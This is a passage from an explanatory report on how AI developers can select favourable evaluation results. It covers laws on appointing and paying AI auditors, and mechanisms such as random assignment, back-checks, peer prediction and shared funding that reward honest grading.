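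| 20 | 6.87 | 97% |

The first few evaluations raise the expected best grade most. The chance of passing keeps rising with further evaluations, so a developer who only needs a pass has more reason to continue.

Combining grades reduces the problem because it makes each evaluation less noisy. Suppose the developer orders five panels of seven independent graders and publishes the highest of the five final grades. The published grade averages 5.53 if the panels use the median and 5.44 if they use the mean. Both are lower than the 6.16 from five single graders but still too high, and the median has no advantage over the mean.

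A reader who knew how many evaluations the developer had ordered could correct for this by subtracting the expected excess. But the reader usually sees only one grade and doesn't know whether there were others.

The best-documented case of AI developers choosing which results to publish concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If those versions had all been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard deviations above their true score by chance alone.

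The versions weren't necessarily equally good, as LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, pointed out in its reply. A developer who tests 27 versions and keeps the winner may have found a better model, in which case the high score is partly deserved. To see what chance alone could do, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points. If people keep voting after the release, the leaderboard gradually corrects inflated scores, because the new votes are not selected and come to outweigh the old ones.

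Publishing a score for a version other than the one released is harder to defend. Meta announced Llama 4 with a second-place LMArena score from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena said afterwards that it had updated its policies to prevent a repeat. In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers, so it now earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

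Safety evaluations are open to the same kind of selection if developers control publication. OpenAI said in 2025 that it regularly makes outside assessments public, for instance by summarising them in the document that accompanies a new model. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which it says it does for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review.

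The contract excerpts OpenAI released go somewhat further than those reasons require. They make the assessor's findings confidential, along with the terms of the agreement, and require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes anything from the work. The excerpts don't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval to confidentiality and accuracy, although they also don't give it a right to reject a report for being unfavourable. The published reports show that assessors can publish findings, but without a list of all the assessments OpenAI has ordered, outsiders can't tell whether some findings stayed unpublished.

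### Who appoints and pays AI auditors

New laws in Illinois and California regulate how auditors of AI developers work, but they mostly let developers choose and pay their own auditors. The table compares these laws with OpenAI's arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer may pay, whatever the result | The public and the state, with redactions |
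| California SB 813 | The party being assessed, if it wants an assessment | That party may pay, at market rates and whatever the result | No duty to publish |
| California AB 1405 | Not set by the act | The party being audited may pay a reasonable fee | The party being audited |
| OpenAI's outside assessments | OpenAI | OpenAI offers payment, whatever the result, and some assessors decline it | The public, if OpenAI approves |

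Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits begin in 2028, and a developer that fails to have one faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

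The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a good report. But the developer hires an auditor every year, and the audit provisions don't stop it from switching to a different one. An auditor who wants to be rehired can therefore have a reason to be lenient, even though this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

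The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These terms are close to the compromise that the security argument supports, although the parties could still disagree about what is necessary.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. This makes it hard to hide a bad report once the auditor has delivered it. However, Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, to find and fix problems. This is sensible advice, but a trial would also let a developer learn privately how strict a particular auditor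 is.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with this law, which includes following the developer's own published safety framework. A good report therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that a model is safe. The developer writes the framework, so it has a large part in setting the standard as well as in choosing the auditor.

**California.** Both California laws date from September 2026. The official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also write procedures for suspending one that has a serious conflict of interest. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and no developer has to hire a designated organisation. A developer that does hire one chooses it from those the state has designated.

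Designation should keep out incompetent or captured auditors, but it can't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the honest ones. The developer may also have a legal reason to want a completed audit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), allows only registered auditors to conduct audits of whether AI controls meet state law, starting in January 2029. These auditors may not audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who worked on its subject matter for the developer in the previous 12 months. A reasonable audit fee does not by itself count as a forbidden interest.

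AB 1405 offers some protection against developers selecting the evidence, because the auditor's report must state any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. A reader could then see where the auditor had to guess. But the auditor's duty is to give the report to the audited party, which may have little reason to share it.

**Voluntary pledges.** The White House accord, which executives of six technology companies signed in late September, is not legally enforceable, so no one outside a company can use it to make the company accept a particular auditor or publish the auditor's findings.

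Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to hosting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator may hear about a failed test that nobody would have thought to send to an outsider. This would help when a company selects the evidence, provided that the evaluator can follow up on what they hear and report it. A company could still choose a sympathetic evaluator, because under a voluntary pledge it can decide whom to admit.

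Under draft EU rules from March 2026, which Uuk discusses for the Future of Life Institute, the European Commission would itself appoint the experts who evaluate a model in its investigations. It could demand the model's weights and the same levels of access as the developer's employees. It could also require the developer to switch off any logging that would let the developer follow the evaluation.

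This would take the choice of grader and much of the choice of evidence away from the developer. Uuk supports these powers but finds the independence criteria too weak. The draft looks at formal ties over the previous 12 months but leaves out others, such as research funding and free computing, and it doesn't require experts to declare their interests. Uuk accepts that strict rules would be impractical at first, because so few qualified people have no recent connection with a developer, and proposes letting people move directly from industry into evaluation until August 2028. The draft also doesn't provide for publishing the evaluations' findings, so the public might still not see them.

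## Payments, checks and appointment rules that reward honest grading

Even a panel that the developer didn't choose may include someone who would profit from a false grade. An organiser can make honesty the better choice for that grader by reducing what they stand to gain or by raising the expected penalty for a false grade.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a grader gains *g* if a false report moves the final grade, and the report moves it with probability *p*. The organiser catches a false report with probability *q* and fines the grader *F*. A grader who cares only about money reports honestly when the expected fine is at least as large as the expected gain:

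*qF* ≥ *pg*.

If *g* is $200,000 and *q* is 10%, the fine must be at least $2 million when the report is certain to move the grade, but only $400,000 when the report has a 20% chance of moving it. This condition and the dollar examples are this reference report's own calculations.

The median can help by lowering *p*. In the pass-mark example, one report had a 31% chance of deciding the result for a borderline model, which would require a fine of about $625,000. For a model that nearly everyone would pass, the chance was 1.5%, and a fine of $29,000 would be enough. These figures overstate the median's advantage over the mean. A report under the mean nearly always moves the grade but moves it less, so *g* is smaller.

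Organisers will sometimes fine an honest grader by mistake. If that happens with probability *r*, the condition becomes (*q* − *r*)*F* ≥ *pg*. With a 5% chance of a mistaken fine and *p* at 20%, the fine must double to $800,000. An honest grader would then lose an average of $40,000 per assessment to mistaken fines, and would refuse the work unless the fee covered it.

A large enough fine would make an inflator report honestly under the mean as well as the median, but the inflator's peak would still be 10. Changing who appoints and pays the grader can remove the reason for wanting a 10, which brings the peak back to the honest grade and makes the theorem on the median useful again.

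### A trial with environmental auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat tried both approaches together. Since 1996 it had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

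Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they reported.
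- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors or reporting the results to the regulator.

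| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings within the limit in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. That the same firms reported more truthfully under different incentives also suggests that auditors with close ties to clients can be impartial.

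Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties, because the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

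The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant, and a reputation for leniency would still bring them business if they weren't assigned at random.

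They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, based on strong assumptions. Gujarat later adopted part of the package. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. The research funder 3ie, which supported the study, dates the revised scheme to January 2015.

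Random assignment and pay from a central pool don't depend on what the auditors measure, so an organiser could use both for AI. The main obstacle is the small number of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If there were only three or four possible evaluators, a developer would find it much easier to cultivate good relations with all of them. Random assignment is also less efficient when evaluators need months to learn how a company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

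Back-checks are harder to use for AI safety grades than for pollution readings, which a second laboratory can check using the same method. Two honest experts can read the same evidence and give a model grades of 4 and 6. A penalty for disagreeing would fall on honest outliers, including a grader who alone had found a serious flaw. An organiser could still rerun a sample of tests on the same version of the model, read the transcripts, and check that the evaluator counted the results correctly. This would expose invented or careless evidence, which was the main problem in Gujarat, but not lenient judgement of accurate evidence.

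### Paying graders for how their reports relate to others'

*Peer prediction* pays each grader according to how their reports relate to other graders' reports, so it does not require a known true answer. It assumes that two people who examine the same model carefully will agree more often than chance, because both are observing real properties of the model.

Suppose graders use the 70% tests from the jury example to pass or fail many models, half of them dangerous. A mechanism by Shnayder and colleagues, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, set out with several others, pays a grader for each model as follows:

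reward = (1 if the grader agrees with a colleague, 0 if not) − (how often they would agree by chance)

The organiser estimates the chance of agreement from models that only one of the two graded. If both pass half of those models, they agree by chance 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. When both report honestly, they agree if both tests are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The average reward is the difference, 0.08.

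| How the two graders report | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report their test results | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| One reports test results, the other passes everything | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both pass everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both pass models whose safety report is longer than average | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

A simple payment for agreement would reward graders for passing everything, and subtracting chance agreement removes that reward. But the last row shows a worse problem. If half of the models have long safety reports, two graders who grade only by report length earn six times as much as two honest ones, and they don't have to pay for testing.

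Gao and colleagues consider mechanisms that pay graders only on the basis of their reports, work for any group of three or more, and don't require the organiser to know how the graders' evidence is distributed. They show that such mechanisms can't distinguish evidence about quality that takes effort to gather from an effortless cue that everyone can see. For every mechanism of this kind, there are situations in which all the graders would be better off using the cue. Gao and colleagues also describe the experimental evidence as mixed, with honest reporting in some studies and coordination on uninformative reports in another.

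Graders can gain by coordinating even when most of the panel is honest. Suppose the organiser compares each grader with a random colleague on a panel of seven. If two graders grade by length and the rest are honest, those two each earn 0.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.083 on average, slightly more than the 0.08 for honesty. If three do so, they each earn 0.167. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) studies this kind of joint deviation and includes an example in which 40 of 100 agents deviate.

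The usual proofs assume that graders gain only from the peer-prediction payment. Suppose a grader's test fails a model, but the grader would gain $200,000 if the model passed, and a false pass has a 20% chance of changing the result. Lying then has an expected gain of $40,000. It also reduces the chance of agreeing with an honest colleague from 58% to 42%, so the difference between the payments for agreeing and disagreeing must be at least $40,000 ÷ 0.16 = $250,000 to deter it. Honest graders would then gain $125,000 on 58% of models and lose $125,000 on the other 42%. If the colleague passes every model, honesty brings no reward.

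In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) compared payment mechanisms using simulations and real student grading data. The mechanisms that most reliably paid good graders more than bad ones were also highly vulnerable to strategic reports. Adding statistical models of how people grade sometimes improved both the reliability of the payments and their resistance to strategic reports.

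*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) relaxes the older assumption that people value each extra unit of reward equally. When that assumption is false, as when a student grader cares only about getting an A, people may not report honestly. The paper develops mechanisms that keep honesty attractive to anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. These could suit safety graders who mainly want to be invited back, but they don't offset what a grader gains from the final grade itself.

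Another assumption is that graders report everything they observe, but safety graders may read hundreds of pages and report a single letter grade. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Monroe, 2025) studies graders who have detailed evidence but can report only one of two answers. Under several well-known mechanisms, most of the equilibria found in the simpler setting disappear, though Monroe proposes a more robust mechanism.

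*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment rule in which graders rank items and are paid for each pair they put in the same order as another grader. The rule rewards honesty if a grader's sincere ordering of any two items is more likely than not to match the other grader's. The stronger guarantee, that coordinated false rankings don't pay better, applies only if graders can't coordinate through outside labels, but a panel that ranks companies can always use their names to agree on alphabetical order.

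To reward honest grading, a payment must depend on something related to the grader's own evidence. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research, describes a proposed payment that depended on an unrelated statistic. Graders could earn at least as much by reporting the same grade every time as by reporting honestly, and the research system's internal reviewer rejected the proposal.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes scoring each language model under evaluation by how much its answer helps an expert predict another model's answer. The method is meant to resist deception by models stronger than the expert. However, it assumes that the expert is honest, which is in doubt when the expert has a stake in the grade.

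### Spot checks by trusted evaluators

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler payment scheme. A trusted evaluator repeats some of the assessments, and the organiser pays graders for agreeing with that evaluator. All other assessments earn a fixed fee. Since no grader's pay depends on what other graders report, graders gain nothing by coordinating, and honesty can be a dominant strategy.

If careful testing costs a grader $20,000 and earns an average of $100,000 more than guessing when the organiser checks, the organiser must check at least 20% of assessments to make careful testing worthwhile. If a false grade would also bring the grader an expected $40,000 from the developer, the organiser must check at least 60% or increase the reward.

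Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, adding any suitable peer prediction mechanism they know of never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. The organiser would have to overcome the group's reason to coordinate, rather than only persuade each grader separately, as with the simpler payment.

De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017) show in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* that the number of direct checks must grow in proportion to the number of graders, which makes large groups hard to check. They propose a hierarchy in which a supervisor checks the top level and each level checks the one below, so the supervisor's work stays constant. A panel of seven doesn't need this, but a company employing thousands of people to label AI answers might. In either case, someone must find a trusted evaluator to put at the top, and a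 developer will have a strong reason to influence that person.

### Scoring grades against later incidents

An organiser could avoid relying on anyone's judgement by waiting to see what a model does. Graders would forecast the probability of a defined event, such as a serious incident within a year, and the organiser would score them with a *proper scoring rule*, one that rewards honest probabilities. The squared error in Hao and Duan's labelling scheme is an example:

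penalty = (reported probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't.

As de Alfaro and colleagues point out, these rules need an observable outcome, and there is none when a low grade stops a release. Developers may also hide incidents, and it can be hard to tell whether the model or its user was to blame.

The incentive to report honestly is weak when the event is rare. A grader who believes the risk is 5% but reports 1% increases the expected penalty by only 0.04² = 0.0016. The organiser would have to multiply the penalty by $25 million to offset an expected gain of $40,000 from lying. An honest grader would then lose about $22.6 million if the incident happened. In the 95% of cases where it didn't, a grader who reported 1% would get a smaller penalty than one who reported 5%.

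Forecasts of common events that resolve quickly work better. Suppose a grader believes there is a 50% chance that an outside team will bypass the model's safeguards within a month, but reports 10%. This misreport adds 0.16 to the expected penalty, so a multiplier of $250,000 is enough. These forecasts can't replace a safety grade, since they leave out rare disasters, but they could show whether a grader is consistently too optimistic. Unlike peer prediction, they give graders no reason to coordinate their answers.

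### Who should pay AI evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a shared fund similar to the central pool in Gujarat. Developers would contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Independent management is also meant to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money.

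Such a fund would free an assessor from having to please any one developer. But all developers may want assessments that don't delay releases, and if contributions are voluntary they can threaten to stop paying. The pool in Gujarat was safer from this threat because the researchers had raised the money themselves. A legal duty to contribute would remove much of the threat, and drawing assessors at random would prevent the fund's managers from favouring lenient ones.

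**Licensed private verifiers.** Under another approach, the government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Supporters argue that these verifiers would understand the technology better than a government agency would and that competition would keep their standards up to date. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire one.

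AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, so competition among verifiers could reward leniency. Fathom, a nonprofit that drafted model legislation for this approach, interviewed evaluators for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that paid work will always look less impartial, and that accreditors are needed to hold all evaluators to the same rules.

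Accreditation gives a verifier something to lose, which raises *F*. It has little effect on *q* unless the accreditor rechecks the verifier's assessments. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certificates, and they still filed false reports. A licensing scheme would be more convincing if the state also assigned verifiers at random and repeated some of their tests.

**Liability insurance.** A proposal in AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy insurance against the harm their systems cause. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a reason to assess the developer carefully. There is a precedent in Germany. According to Koivula and Tlaie, after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection organisations.

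An AI failure, unlike a boiler explosion, could affect many countries at once. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and the insurer has $1 billion in capital. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $1 billion, so its premium would reflect a hundredth of the risk. Insurance is therefore better suited to smaller and more frequent harms. Governments could cover larger losses, but the insurer would then have less reason to investigate them. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance needs clear liability laws to create the right incentives.

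### Rules for the graders themselves

Most evaluators have some connection with developers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present. Fathom says the field has no shared definition of a conflict of interest. Even unpaid evaluators depend on developers for access. Koivula and Tlaie propose giving assessors sufficient access and a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalising companies that retaliate.

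Organisers can also require graders to disclose their interests and recuse themselves from grading companies in which they have a stake. Strict recusal could leave a panel without the people who know most about a model. Applying it company by company reduces the problem, since someone who owns shares in one developer can still grade the others, although they may want to mark down its rivals. Disclosure alone doesn't change incentives, but it helps an organiser estimate how many graders have a stake and decide whether to use a grade ranked below the median as the panel's result.

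Publishing each grader's marks would let outsiders look for favouritism, which became harder to do in figure skating when judges' marks were anonymous. But it would also let a developer punish a harsh grader or confirm that a friendly one had kept a promise. An organiser could reduce these risks by publishing the marks without names at first and giving the names to independent researchers in confidence. The researchers could then compare each grader's record with their declared interests, and graders would know in advance about this check.
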